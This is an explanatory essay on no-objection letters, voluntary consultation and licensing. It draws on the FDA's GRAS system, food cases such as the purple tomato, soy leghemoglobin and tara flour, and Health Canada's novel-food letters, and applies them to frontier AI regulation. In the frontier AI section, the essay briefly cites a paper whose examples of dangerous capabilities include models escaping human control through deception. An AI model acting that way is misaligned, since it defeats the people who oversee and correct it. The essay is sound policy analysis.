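# No-objection letters and voluntary consultation as an alternative to licensing frontier AI

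## How licensing, no-objection review and voluntary consultation differ

Pre-market review means checking a product's safety before its maker sells it. Governments use it for foods, chemicals, medicines and medical devices, and some now use or debate it for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Under licensing, also called affirmative approval, nobody may release a product until the regulator approves it. Under no-objection review, the maker may release the product unless the regulator objects, usually within a fixed time. Under voluntary consultation, the maker may ask the regulator to review the product before release but is not legally required to.

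Federal review of frontier models in the United States is voluntary in 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models, and bills before Congress would replace this arrangement with a stricter one. Regulators of food, chemicals and drugs have used versions of licensing, no-objection review and voluntary consultation for decades, and their experience is the best available evidence of how each works in practice.

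### One tomato under three rules

In March 2020 Norfolk Plant Sciences, a company at the John Innes Centre in Norwich, England, sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a safety assessment of a purple tomato. The tomato carries two snapdragon genes that make it produce anthocyanins, pigments also found in blueberries and blackberries. The company had no legal duty to consult the FDA. It sent more information on five later dates, and in June 2023 the FDA closed the file with a letter in which it said it had "no further questions" about food from the tomato "at this time". The FDA attributed the safety judgement to the company, writing of its "understanding" that the company had concluded the tomato was as safe as others on the market. It also noted the company's view that no FDA approval was necessary, and reminded the company that it remained responsible for selling safe food.

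Such a document is a no-objection letter: a regulator's written statement that it has no questions or objections, which need not amount to a finding of safety. In its guidance on these consultations, the FDA states that it does not carry out a comprehensive scientific review of the developer's data. News reports gave a different impression. The Packer's *FDA on purple tomatoes* described the letter as following "a comprehensive review", and CP24's *Why you might see purple tomatoes at the grocery store next year* (2025) had the tomato "approved in the United States in 2022". The FDA approved nothing, in that year or any other. (The date probably refers to a separate plant-pest review by the Department of Agriculture.)

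If the FDA reviewed the same tomato under licensing, no-objection review and voluntary consultation, and each time wrote to say it was satisfied, the company could sell the tomato in all three cases.

The three systems differ in what happens if the agency has doubts. A refused licence keeps the tomato off the market, and so does a timely objection under no-objection review. Under voluntary consultation, the company could sell the tomato despite an unfavourable reply. To stop it, the FDA would have to use its general powers against unsafe or unlawful food, perhaps after the tomatoes had reached the shops.

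Suppose instead that the agency never answers, because it is short of staff or the file sits in a queue. Under licensing, the company must wait until it gets an answer. Under no-objection review with, say, a 90-day limit, it may sell on day 91. Under voluntary consultation, it could have sold on day one, and it didn't have to contact the agency in the first place.

### Five questions to ask of any regime

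The name of a regime is a poor guide to how it works. Five questions do better:

1. Must the developer notify the regulator before release?
2. Who makes the finding that the product is safe?
3. What does silence permit?
4. Who bears the burden of proof?
5. What can the regulator do after release?

Notification comes first because a regulator cannot object to a product it does not know about. The default rule is what the law allows when the regulator has said nothing. The burden of proof is the duty to persuade, and the side that bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

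A legislature can set the default rule and the burden of proof separately, although people often treat them as one thing because strict laws usually set both against the maker. For example, a law could allow sale if the regulator doesn't respond within 90 days, but let the regulator refuse any maker that provides too little evidence during that time. The maker would then have to persuade the regulator only if the regulator read the file in time.

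The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) distinguishes general permits from specific ones, drawing on work by the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl. For a general permit, an agency writes the conditions once and anyone who meets them may proceed, which can come close to letting firms judge their own eligibility. For a specific permit, an applicant files information about its own case and waits for a decision. Licensing, in the sense that matters for frontier AI, means requiring a specific permit.

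### Self-certification, third-party certification and no-objection review

The second question, about who makes the finding, has its own technical literature under the name "conformity assessment", which means showing that a product meets specified requirements. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Carnahan and Phelps (2018) divide the work into testing, inspecting or auditing; deciding whether the evidence is good enough; issuing a statement to that effect, called an attestation; and sometimes continuing to check afterwards. *Learn the Basics*, an older NIST primer, sorts the people involved into a first party (the maker), a second (the buyer) and a third (an independent body), and gives government a separate role.

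Self-certification is the maker's own formal finding that its product meets the legal safety standard. The trade term for such a first-party statement is "supplier's declaration of conformity" (Standards Portal, *Conformity assessment approaches*). Under American food law, for example, makers may determine for themselves that a food substance is GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"), which exempts it from approval as an additive.

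In third-party certification, an outside body issues the statement that a product meets the requirements. For many medical devices in Europe, this is done by notified bodies, which are often private organisations. EU member states designate them, but device makers pay them, which complicates their claim to independence. In slides on conformity assessment, NIST says the third party has no interest in dealings between maker and buyer, but adds in brackets that it has a financial interest in the assessment.

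In no-objection review, the regulator does not attest to anything about the product, whether it lets its deadline pass or writes that it has "no further questions." Self-certification determines who makes the finding, while no-objection review determines what the maker may do if the regulator doesn't respond, so a single law can use both. The maker certifies the product, and the regulator has a period in which to object. The purple tomato went through a looser version, in which the company reached its own conclusion and then chose to show it to the FDA.

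A certificate is only as good as the standard behind it, whoever signs it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot can pass a standard that covers the electrical safety of its cord but not its heating element, and still be dangerous.

### Health Canada's "letter of no objection"

Canada's health department, Health Canada, issues a "letter of no objection" for novel foods, which include foods with no history of safe use and many foods from genetically modified plants. A company may not sell a novel food until the letter arrives, so this is licensing rather than no-objection review, despite the letter's name. Under the Government of Canada's *Food and Drug Regulations* (2018), "no person shall sell or advertise for sale a novel food" without first notifying the minister and receiving a written notice in return. In its *Guidelines for the Safety Assessment of Novel Foods* (2006), Health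 Canada identifies the letter of no objection as that notice.

A companion section of the *Food and Drug Regulations* (2018) gives the minister 45 days to accept a notification or ask for more scientific information, and then 90 days to assess whatever the company sends. No clause allows the company to sell the food if the minister misses a deadline. The section does not provide for a formal refusal, and doesn't need to, because a company without a letter is already barred from selling. The minister sends the letter only if the information "establishes" that the food is safe, so the maker bears the burden of proof.

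In practice, reviews are slower than the regulations suggest. Health Canada's *Food and Nutrition Directorate Pre-Market Submission Management Process* (2021) sets a target of 410 days from receipt to decision, to be met in 90 percent of cases. The guidelines explain part of the gap, since they start the 90-day period only once the data are complete. Under true no-objection review, if a regulator needed 410 days but had only 135, most products would go on sale unexamined. In Canada, the company has to wait for the decision. If the department rejects the submission, it closes the file, and the company may submit again.

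So the letter works as a licence despite its name. Health Canada also reaches its own conclusion, as a licensing body does, though neither necessarily runs its own experiments. Norfolk's American subsidiary submitted the same purple tomato in September 2024. According to Health Canada's *Novel food information* on the tomato, department scientists examined where the new genes had been inserted, compared the fruit's nutrients with those of ordinary tomatoes and looked for toxins and allergens. Their counterparts in Australia and New Zealand reviewed the assessment. The Canadian scientists found, for example, that vitamin K was slightly below the usual range, and judged the difference too small to matter. The data still came from the company, and the nutrient comparison used only five purple plants and five controls from one British glasshouse.

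The Canadian review took about eleven months, while the voluntary American one took more than three years. This comparison covers only one product, the company was still sending the FDA material a month before the letter, and Canada probably received a more complete file. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the voluntary route is faster.

Health Canada also issues no-objection letters for food packaging, but packaging makers are not required to request them. Formosa Plastics (2023), a resin producer, told customers that because the letters are not a legal requirement it "no longer requests nor obtains" them. One company's choice does not show how many others have done the same. Health Canada's *Consultation* (2026), published in August, called the voluntary framework "ill-suited" to overseeing an increasingly complex market and proposed mandatory notification. The department had not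 decided whether companies must notify it before distribution or could do so within a set period afterward. The paper reports no injuries from unreviewed packaging. The department's concern is that it does not know what packaging is on the market, and it expects more recycled plastic and new materials.

These letters can have similar wording but different legal effects. For infant formula, Canada issues a "Letter of No Further Questions", after which the product may go on sale. The FDA used nearly the same words for the tomato, but its letter had no legal effect on whether the company could sell it.

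Licensing also has a gap, because someone must first decide which products need a licence. A developer can argue that a food from a gene-edited plant is not "novel", and if that argument passes Health Canada's check, the licensing rule does not apply to the food. Health Canada describes the check on its *Novel foods* page about its transparency initiative, and warns that the check is not a safety assessment.

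The table below compares the regimes on the same five questions. Its entries are simplified, and bills before Congress differ too much from one another to share a row.

| Regime | Must the maker notify? | Who finds it safe? | What does silence permit? | Who bears the burden? | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAS food ingredients, US | No | Maker | Sale | FDA | Contest the status; seize food |
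| Engineered crops, US | No | Developer | Sale | FDA | Seizure; recall |
| New chemicals, US, before 2016 | Yes | No finding required | Manufacture after 90 days | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Restrict use |
| New chemicals, US, since 2016 | Yes | EPA | Nothing | Largely the maker | Restrict use |
| New drugs, US, 1938–1962 | Yes | Maker, unless the FDA refused | Sale, normally after 60 days | Maker, if the FDA acted in time | Suspend clearance |
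| New drugs, US, since 1962 | Yes | FDA | Nothing | Maker | Withdraw approval |
| Higher-risk medical devices, EU | Yes, to a notified body | Notified body | Nothing | Maker | Suspend certificate; order withdrawal |
| Frontier AI, US federal review, 2026 | No | Developer, if anyone | Release | Government | Existing general powers |
| Frontier AI, California's SB 53 | Must publish a report by release | Developer | Release | State | Fines |

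### Why the choice matters for frontier AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential definition of a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples were models that help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mount catastrophic cyberattacks, spread disinformation tailored to each reader, or escape human control through deception. The definition uses "could" because it has to cover a model before anyone knows what the model can do. They conceded that it was too imprecise for a statute and suggested, as a first approximation, counting models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power. Whoever drafts an AI law therefore has to decide which models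 it covers, the same problem that arises in regulating novel foods.

Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. A regulator might therefore see only a few dozen files a year, which makes individual licensing more practical than it would be for thousands of food ingredients. But having so few companies also means that a single refusal can seriously weaken a voluntary scheme. If one frontier developer stays away, the government may lack information about the most capable model in existence, whereas a resin producer that stops asking Health Canada for letters accounts for only a small part of a large market.

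Leading developers release new models every few months, so they would release several more before a review as long as Health Canada's 410 days was finished. Under licensing, a review that slow would delay useful products and put the regulator under heavy pressure to hurry. Under a no-objection rule, the releases would go ahead, and the public would be using models that nobody in government had finished examining.

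A regulator's mistake can be harder to correct with an AI model than with food. Shops can take a bad tomato off the shelves, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that AI models can spread quickly and beyond the reach of their safeguards. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a thief has copied them, no authority can collect every copy. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but that does nothing about a weapon someone has already built with the model's help. Checks before release therefore matter more when the remedies afterwards are weak.

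This is a strong argument for a gate, but it does not settle which kind, since a gate can also fail. Anderljung and colleagues stress that testing can miss dangerous capabilities and that new techniques can add to a model's abilities after release, so a regulator could review a model in good faith and still be wrong to approve it. They think voluntary certification alone is probably insufficient and put forward two stronger options, a licensing regime and a supervisory authority that can impose penalties. They also warn against both overregulating and moving too slowly. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim.

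Under any of these rules, a developer who wants to persuade someone that a model is safe needs more than test results. It needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Under licensing, a regulator has to accept that argument before release; under no-objection review, it has to find any flaw before a deadline; and under voluntary consultation, it may never see the argument.

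## Food ingredients that makers declare safe: the GRAS system

In the United States, almost anything a company deliberately adds to food is by law a food additive, and nobody may sell food containing a new additive until the FDA issues a regulation allowing it. Congress created this licensing system in 1958. In the same act, it exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) but did not specify who decides whether a substance qualifies, which allowed makers to decide for themselves.

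The exemption avoided needless petitions for ingredients that cooks had used for generations, such as salt, vinegar and baking powder. The FDA published a list of GRAS substances but conceded in the regulation that a complete list was impracticable, according to *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* (2022), a case note from the Food and Drug Law Institute. Congress did not limit the exemption to old foods, so a substance that nobody ate in 1958 can qualify if there is good enough scientific evidence that it is safe. Companies now use the exemption for new sweeteners, enzymes and proteins.

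### What the test requires

Under the statute, a substance is GRAS if experts "qualified by scientific training and experience" generally recognise that it has been adequately shown to be safe under the conditions of its intended use. Safety can be shown through scientific studies or, for substances already in food before 1958, through long common use. FDA regulations define "safe" to mean that competent scientists are reasonably certain the substance is not harmful as used.

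The test applies to each use of an ingredient, so the same ingredient can pass in one food and fail in another. The FDA lists caffeine as GRAS in cola, but in November 2010 it warned four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks that the caffeine in their products was an unsafe additive.

The safety standard for GRAS is at least as high as the one for additives, though people often assume it is lower. According to the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* page, a company relying on scientific studies needs "the same quantity and quality" of evidence as it would for additive approval. That evidence must also be generally available, which ordinarily means published. Unpublished studies may support the case but are not enough on their own. A company with excellent but unpublished toxicology studies could therefore win approval for an additive and still fail the GRAS test.

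A company may reach a GRAS conclusion without telling the FDA or anyone else, yet the conclusion is a claim about what outside experts already accept. If only the company has the key studies, outside experts can't have recognised the ingredient as safe. Defenders of the system can reply that the law requires public evidence but not a public announcement, so a baker who relies on forty published papers about an enzyme need not tell anyone. That reply is fair for a well-studied enzyme but poor for a new substance, because experts can hardly judge an ingredient without knowing that it exists, how the company makes it and how much of it people will eat.

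Secrecy also makes estimates of total exposure unreliable. When the FDA reviews an additive, it must consider how much people will probably consume and the cumulative effect in the diet, as the federal court noted in *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al*, a challenge to the GRAS rules. Suppose one company adds a new fibre to bread and calculates that people will eat 3 grams a day, against a safe limit of 5. A second company adds the same fibre to yogurt and gets the same result. Each calculation is correct for its own product, but neither company knows about the other, and someone who eats both products gets 6 grams a day.

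### Soy leghemoglobin and the voluntary notice

From the 1970s, a company could petition the FDA to affirm its GRAS conclusion in a regulation, but the process was slow. In 1997 the FDA proposed replacing these petitions with a simpler voluntary notice. It ran the new system as a pilot from 1998 and finalized it in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016). Soy leghemoglobin, the protein that makes the Impossible Burger look and taste like beef, went through the system twice.

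Soy leghemoglobin is a protein that carries iron and occurs in the root nodules of soybean plants, a part that people don't normally eat. Impossible Foods, a Californian company, produces it in genetically engineered yeast. In 2014 a panel of experts chosen for the company concluded that the protein was GRAS, and the company sent the FDA a notice.

A GRAS notice has seven parts. The company signs and certifies the notice, describes the substance and how it is made, and estimates how much of it people will eat. It also reports any natural limit on use (some ingredients taste too strong to eat in large amounts) and any history of consumption before 1958. The main part is a narrative explaining why qualified experts would agree that the use is safe. A list of the supporting studies follows, marking which are generally available. The notice broadly resembles a safety case, but the company must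 also meet the unusual requirement of showing that other people find its argument convincing.

Companies usually convene an expert panel, but they may instead use one consultant or their own staff. A panel typically has three or four members, often senior toxicologists, who read the dossier and sign a joint conclusion.

Once the FDA accepts a notice for filing, it has 180 days to reply and may take another 90, but a late reply does not delay sales. Its reviewers read the company's account and ask the company questions, but they don't repeat the experiments.

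In 2015 the reviewers told Impossible Foods that its arguments did not establish the protein's safety. Their concerns included possible allergic reactions and the yeast proteins that remained in the product. In November the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, and it did. The following July the company launched the burger in a New York restaurant, relying on the panel's conclusion. Most of the public learned of the reviewers' doubts in August 2017, when the *New York Times* reported on documents that campaigners had obtained under freedom of information law.

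The company sent a second notice in October 2017 with a new feeding study in rats, and in July 2018 the FDA replied that it had no questions. Nobody has shown that the burger harmed anyone in the meantime, and the company's original judgement seems to have been right. Still, customers ate the protein for two years while the only government scientists who had examined the file considered its safety unproven.

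The same protein was also subject to a true licensing rule, because colour additives have no GRAS exemption and the protein counts as a colouring in raw burgers sold in supermarkets. Impossible Foods had to petition the FDA for that use, and could not sell its raw burgers in supermarkets until the agency approved the colouring in 2019.

### What a company may do after each reply

The FDA closes a notice with one of three letters. A "no questions" letter, like the one for the purple tomato, does not change the company's right to sell. It is useful mainly because food manufacturers often want to see one before they buy from a supplier.

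In an "insufficient basis" letter, the FDA tells the company that the notice does not support its conclusion that the substance is GRAS. This is a serious setback but not an order. If the substance isn't GRAS, it is an unapproved additive and selling it is illegal, with or without a letter. If the company keeps selling and the FDA tries to seize its products, the company would probably lose in court. Courts have held that a genuine dispute among qualified experts can defeat a claim of general recognition, and the FDA can supply experts who disagree.

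When a company withdraws its notice, as Impossible Foods did, the FDA sends a "cease to evaluate" letter and reaches no conclusion about the ingredient's safety. The company may still sell the ingredient based on its own conclusion that it is safe. A chart by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, shows how a company can use this route even when it has not resolved the FDA's questions (CSPI, 2024).

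FDA reviewers usually raise problems before they write a letter, so a company that expects a bad answer can withdraw its notice first. This makes the FDA's public inventory of notices hard to interpret. A small number of "insufficient basis" letters may mean that most ingredients are safe, or that companies with weak cases withdraw early. Voluntary review of AI models would have the same problem if developers could end a review whenever they liked.

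### Who makes the safety findings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010). It studied the FDA's procedures and interviewed people with a stake in them, but did not test any food. The GAO found that the FDA reviewed only the conclusions that companies chose to submit and generally did not know about the others. The FDA also did not systematically revisit older GRAS decisions as new science appeared. Among other things, the GAO recommended that the FDA require companies to supply basic information about every GRAS conclusion, such as the substance and its intended use.

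*Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the FDA had dealt with only a few of the GAO's criticisms. The agency finished its notice rule in 2016 but kept notification voluntary, so the rule did not require the basic information that the GAO wanted.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013) classified who had made the safety finding in each of the 451 GRAS notices that companies submitted between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the additive's manufacturer made the finding in 22.4 percent of cases, and an employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer did so in 13.3 percent. In the remaining 64.3 percent, or 290 notices, an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant made the finding.

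The panels also drew on a small group of experts. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 included at least one of the ten busiest experts. James Heimbach, who has organised such panels for decades, defended the practice in KQED's *How the Food Industry Relies on Scientists With Big Tobacco Ties*, saying that companies return to the same people because they have "impeccable credentials". He may well be right, but a toxicologist whose income depends on invitations from manufacturers has a reason to avoid seeming difficult, and experiments on paid auditors in other industries suggest that such incentives affect results.

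The study measured conflicts of interest, not mistakes, and did not show that any of the 451 ingredients was unsafe. Some of the researchers worked for Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), which was urging Congress to have the FDA approve the first use of every new chemical in food. The sample included only notices that the FDA saw, where a government reviewer could catch a biased finding. Conflicts matter more for safety conclusions that makers never sent to the FDA, which the study could not count. A follow-up, *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), reported that the conflicts persisted.

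### Tara flour

In the spring of 2022 Daily Harvest, an American company that delivers frozen meals, began selling a lentil and leek crumble. Within weeks customers reported severe stomach pain and abnormal liver tests. The company recalled the product in June, less than two months after launch. The FDA eventually counted almost 400 reports of illness, and more than 100 of those who fell ill had gone to hospital.

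Daily Harvest ran its own investigation and in July named tara flour as the likely cause. The flour comes from the seeds of a South American tree, and the company had used it for protein. Nobody had sent the FDA a GRAS notice for it. In May 2024, nearly two years after the recall, the agency announced that tara flour did not meet the GRAS standard and was an unapproved additive, because it had found too little safety data and no adequate history of use in food.

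The FDA also said that it had found no evidence proving that the flour caused the outbreak, which sickened hundreds of people. Still, the company had put the flour into a national product with too little evidence to pass the legal test for GRAS status, and the government looked into it only because people fell ill. A reviewer with a complete dossier would probably have noticed that it contained few studies.

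The harm from tara flour was relatively easy to trace because the illnesses were sudden and severe, and the victims had all eaten one product from one company. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of heart disease over twenty years would not produce such a clear pattern. Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, had that kind of effect. Food makers treated them as GRAS for decades, until the FDA withdrew that status in 2015. Two years earlier, the agency had estimated that removing them could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. Mandatory notices might not have helped, since the use of these oils was well known and most experts at first shared the mistaken belief that they were safe. But their history is a reason to be careful with the argument that a lack of visible victims proves an ingredient safe.

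### The defence of the system

Industry's best argument is speed. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the FDA handled 638 notices from the start of the pilot in 1998 to the final rule in 2016, compared with 25 affirmation petitions in the decade before. That is about 35 a year instead of two or three. Part of the gain comes from doing less, since a notice ends in a letter rather than the binding regulation that followed a petition. Even so, a reviewer who reads 35 files lightly may catch more problems than one who reads three carefully, especially if a slow process discourages companies from applying.

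The Congressional Research Service's *Food Additives and GRAS Substances* reports concerns that compulsory review would hamper new products and "may cause disruptions in our food supply", as well as doubts about whether the FDA has enough staff to do it. Many GRAS ingredients are minor variations on familiar ones, and a long review of each would probably add little safety.

Supporters also point to the safety record. In 2013 Michael Taylor, then the FDA's deputy commissioner for foods, said the agency did not see "a pressing public health emergency". But in the same remark, which Pew Charitable Trusts reprinted, he weakened that reassurance by objecting that companies were making decisions on data the FDA could not see. Known disasters are rare, which is evidence against a high rate of acute poisoning, but an agency that doesn't know which ingredients are on sale can't say much about harm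 that develops slowly.

In 2017 the Environmental Defense Fund and other consumer and environmental groups argued in court that the FDA had unlawfully handed its duty to manufacturers. A federal district court in New York ruled for the agency on 30 September 2021. The judge reasoned that Congress had exempted GRAS substances from review and had not said whether notices must be mandatory. In a passage quoted in Sidley's *Food, Drug and Medical Device Update* (2026), the court accepted the government's point that without any rule, companies could still act without notifying the FDA and risk enforcement later. EDF's *Exposed* adds that the court accepted the agency's claim that a rising number of notices showed the programme was working, but it is hard to tell from that number how many companies did not notify the FDA.

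### The August 2026 proposal

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore making notices compulsory. The agency published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August under docket FDA-2025-N-3262, with comments due by 9 December. Companies could still reach their own GRAS conclusions, but would have to send them to the FDA unless one of seven exceptions applied. The exceptions cover, for example, ingredients that already have a "no questions" letter and foods that have been through the FDA's voluntary crop consultations.

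Under the proposal, a company could start selling a new ingredient before sending its notice and keep selling it while the FDA read the notice. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* (2026) quotes the FDA as writing that the rule "does not establish a premarket review program". Latham & Watkins point out that the proposal sets no deadline for sending the notice after sales begin. The requirement to send notices would apply from 18 months after the rule took effect.

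According to *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement*, a memo from the law firm Hogan Lovells (Hahn, Fawell and Hannah, 2026), the FDA would have 45 days to decide whether a submission was complete enough to file, then 180 days to evaluate it. It could extend the evaluation twice, by 90 days each time, bringing the total to 405 days. That is about as long as Health Canada allows itself for a novel food, but Americans could be eating the ingredient throughout, and a product like the lentil crumble could be sold and withdrawn before the FDA finished its evaluation.

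For ingredients already on sale, companies would have one year to file a much shorter submission that names the substance, describes its uses and shows that it was on the market before the rule. They would not have to include safety data. The FDA would post these entries with a notice that posting does not mean it has reviewed them.

The proposal would change the meaning of the three letters only slightly:

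| FDA's reply | What the company may do today | What the proposal would change |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Sell, and remain responsible for safety | Duty to notify met; FDA could expressly rescind the letter |
| Insufficient basis | Sell only at the risk of enforcement | Duty to notify met, but the reply would count against the ingredient |
| Cease to evaluate | Sell on its own conclusion | Duty to notify not met |

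The reform in the last row is the most useful, because a company that withdrew its notice to avoid a bad answer would no longer be in compliance. But Hahn and colleagues observe that the proposal does not make selling an ingredient without a notice a prohibited act, or treat the ingredient as automatically unlawful. The FDA would only count the missing notice as a factor in choosing which substances to review later. A company with weak evidence might reasonably prefer the risk of a later review to a public FDA letter rejecting that evidence.

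Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) criticizes the proposal for its lack of review before sale, its weak penalty, and its treatment of roughly 1,000 undisclosed substances already in food, for which companies would not have to produce evidence of safety. (The figure can only be an estimate, because nobody has a list.) The criticism is fair, but a list of names and uses would still be a large improvement on having none. It would allow the FDA to add up exposure across foods and let outside scientists look for safety problems.

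### Reasons, authority and staff

The FDA wants the change mainly because it cannot police additives it does not know about. In its analysis of the proposal, it expects the information to help it identify supposedly GRAS uses that are really additives needing approval, and to find potentially unsafe ones. Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026) lists more specific complaints, including weak safety analyses, such as those for stevia leaves, and companies that kept selling after a "cease to evaluate" letter. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that officials repeated at an October webinar that the exemption from approval would stay.

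Ten years earlier, in the 2016 rule, the agency had agreed that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require notices. Food Safety Magazine notes that the agency nevertheless wrote that such a requirement "might be within our legal authority." In guidance the next year, it told companies that neither the statute nor its regulations required a notice, though it strongly encouraged them to send one. It had also long maintained that mandatory notices would take too many resources and that enforcement after sale was adequate, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026).

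The legal dispute is now over whether the FDA can require GRAS notices under its general power to write rules for the "efficient enforcement" of the food and drug act. The FDA reasons that it has a duty to identify unapproved additives and needs notices to do so. Opponents can answer that Congress created a compulsory notification system for food packaging in 1997 but not for GRAS substances, which suggests that it left them out deliberately. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide such questions themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading of the law. The FDA must also give a reasoned explanation for reversing its position and consider companies that relied on the old one.

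The 2021 ruling upheld the voluntary system but also named the efficient-enforcement power as a possible basis for a mandatory one. Latham & Watkins expect some challengers to argue that compulsory notices are in effect a form of approval, which the exemption forbids. The FDA's best defence is probably that companies could sell before, during and after review, which makes the rule hard to describe as a licence. This is also the feature that Consumer Reports dislikes most.

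Staffing may be the harder problem. The FDA expects 210 notices a year under the new rule. It has filed a little over 1,200 since 1998, an average of about 43 a year, though recent years have probably been busier. The agency concedes that requiring full notices for every existing use would "likely overburden" it, which is why older ingredients get the short form. If the FDA doesn't add reviewers to handle the new notices, it will either miss its deadlines or read less carefully, and the ingredients will stay on sale either way.

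The health department says it wants to work with Congress to close the GRAS loophole completely, and Latham & Watkins think requiring review before sale would likely take legislation. Congress has considered bills to make notices compulsory but has passed none. Even if the FDA finalises its rule quickly and the courts uphold it, the 18-month delay means companies will probably not have to file notices before 2028.

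## Voluntary consultation on genetically engineered crops

Developers of genetically engineered crops, like makers of GRAS ingredients, may sell their products without telling the FDA. Ingredient makers often do, but crop developers almost always consult the agency first, under a policy from May 1992. At the time, Calgene, a California company, was preparing to sell a slow-ripening tomato called the Flavr Savr, and other firms were asking whether they would need permission for their own crops.

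### The 1992 presumption

The FDA's *Statement of Policy* on new plant varieties took an approach to engineered plants "identical in principle" to the one used for conventional breeding. It judged a food by its characteristics, regardless of the technique that produced them. Breeders had long moved genes between related plants by crossing them, and had caused mutations with chemicals and radiation. The FDA had never found it necessary to review the results routinely before sale. These older methods could also create hazards. In the 1970s, a cross with an inedible wild potato produced a variety with potentially harmful levels of solanine, a natural toxin, though the problem was discovered during development.

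Legally, the policy relies on the GRAS exemption. An added gene puts new DNA, and usually a new protein, into the food. Every plant and animal that people eat contains DNA, so the FDA presumes the added DNA is GRAS. It presumes the same of a new protein, fat or carbohydrate if people already eat much the same substance at similar levels. A substance that differs significantly from anything in the food supply may need approval as an additive, and the FDA gave a new protein sweetener as an example. Toxins that appear unexpectedly fall under the general ban on adulterated food.

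The developer is the first to judge whether the presumption holds for its own plant. The policy includes flow charts that end in "no concerns", "new variety not acceptable" or "consult FDA". If a gene comes from peanuts, for example, the developer should assume that it carries a peanut allergen until tests show otherwise. The charts helped less with proteins that nobody had eaten before, because in 1992 the FDA knew of no practical way to predict whether they would cause allergies.

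Calgene obtained a licence for part of its tomato. To identify the cells that had taken up the new DNA, the company had added a bacterial gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. It petitioned the FDA to approve the resulting protein as a food additive, and the FDA did so in May 1994. In *Biotechnology Notification File No. 000178*, the FDA's internal memo on Norfolk's purple tomato, Zhu (2023) records that the plant was engineered with the same protein. Norfolk could therefore rely on an approval that Calgene had won more than 25 years earlier.

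### From first meeting to closing letter

The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* (1997) describes how a consultation runs. The developer contacts the agency, ideally early in its research, to discuss which tests are appropriate. When the developer thinks it has enough evidence, it sends the agency a summary of its safety and nutritional assessment. The summary identifies the new genes and the proteins they make, and covers possible toxicity and allergies. It also compares the plant's nutrients and natural toxins with those of its parent variety.

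Within ten days, the summary goes to a team that normally includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist. Within four weeks, the team members tell the chair what is missing, and the chair or a colleague takes their questions to the company. They may also ask to meet the company's scientists. The team then writes a memo, and the agency sends a closing letter that follows "the format of previously issued letters". The guidance sets no deadline for that letter.

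The reviewers ask whether any unresolved issue would require legal action if the food went on sale. That is a narrower question than whether the food is safe, because a reviewer could have doubts about a study and still see no grounds for seizing the crop.

Most of Zhu's memo restates what the developer, Norfolk, did and concluded. Norfolk calculated, for example, that if Americans replaced every red tomato with a purple one, they would consume an average of 100 milligrams of the added pigments a day, which is of the same order as what people get from pigment-rich foods such as blueberries. However, Zhu reports in a footnote that the FDA checked this by making its own estimate from newer dietary surveys, and reached a similar conclusion.

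### The letter on MON 810 corn

On 25 September 1996, less than four months after receiving Monsanto's summary, the FDA closed its file on MON 810, a corn engineered to resist a caterpillar called the European corn borer. Its letter, *Biotechnology Consultation Agency Response Letter BNF No. 000034* (Rulis, 1996), is three short paragraphs long.

Its wording is almost identical to that of the purple tomato letter, written 27 years later, including the closing reminder that the company remains responsible. Rulis attributes to Monsanto both the scientific conclusion that the corn is not materially different from other corn in composition or safety and the legal conclusion that it raises no issues requiring FDA approval. He limits the agency's statement that it has "no further questions" to grain and fodder, and to the information Monsanto had presented.

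In at least one early letter, to DNA Plant Technology about a tomato, the FDA added its own view that the variety "does not appear to be significantly altered" under one of the GRAS regulations. This was a modest legal opinion based on the company's description. The MON 810 and purple tomato letters contain no similar opinion.

Official bodies, like newspapers, can misread these letters as approvals. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Biotechnology Consultation Agency Response Letter BNF No. 000034* (2004), an entry in an international register of decisions on modified organisms, lists the result of the Monsanto consultation as approval "without conditions".

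### Why nearly every developer takes part

According to the American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025), "nearly all" engineered plants sold for food have been through a consultation, and the FDA has completed about 200. These figures come from the industry, but they are more believable than a similar claim about GRAS ingredients would be, because other agencies usually know about an engineered crop before farmers grow it. Anyone hoping for similar participation in a voluntary review of AI models needs to know why crop developers take part.

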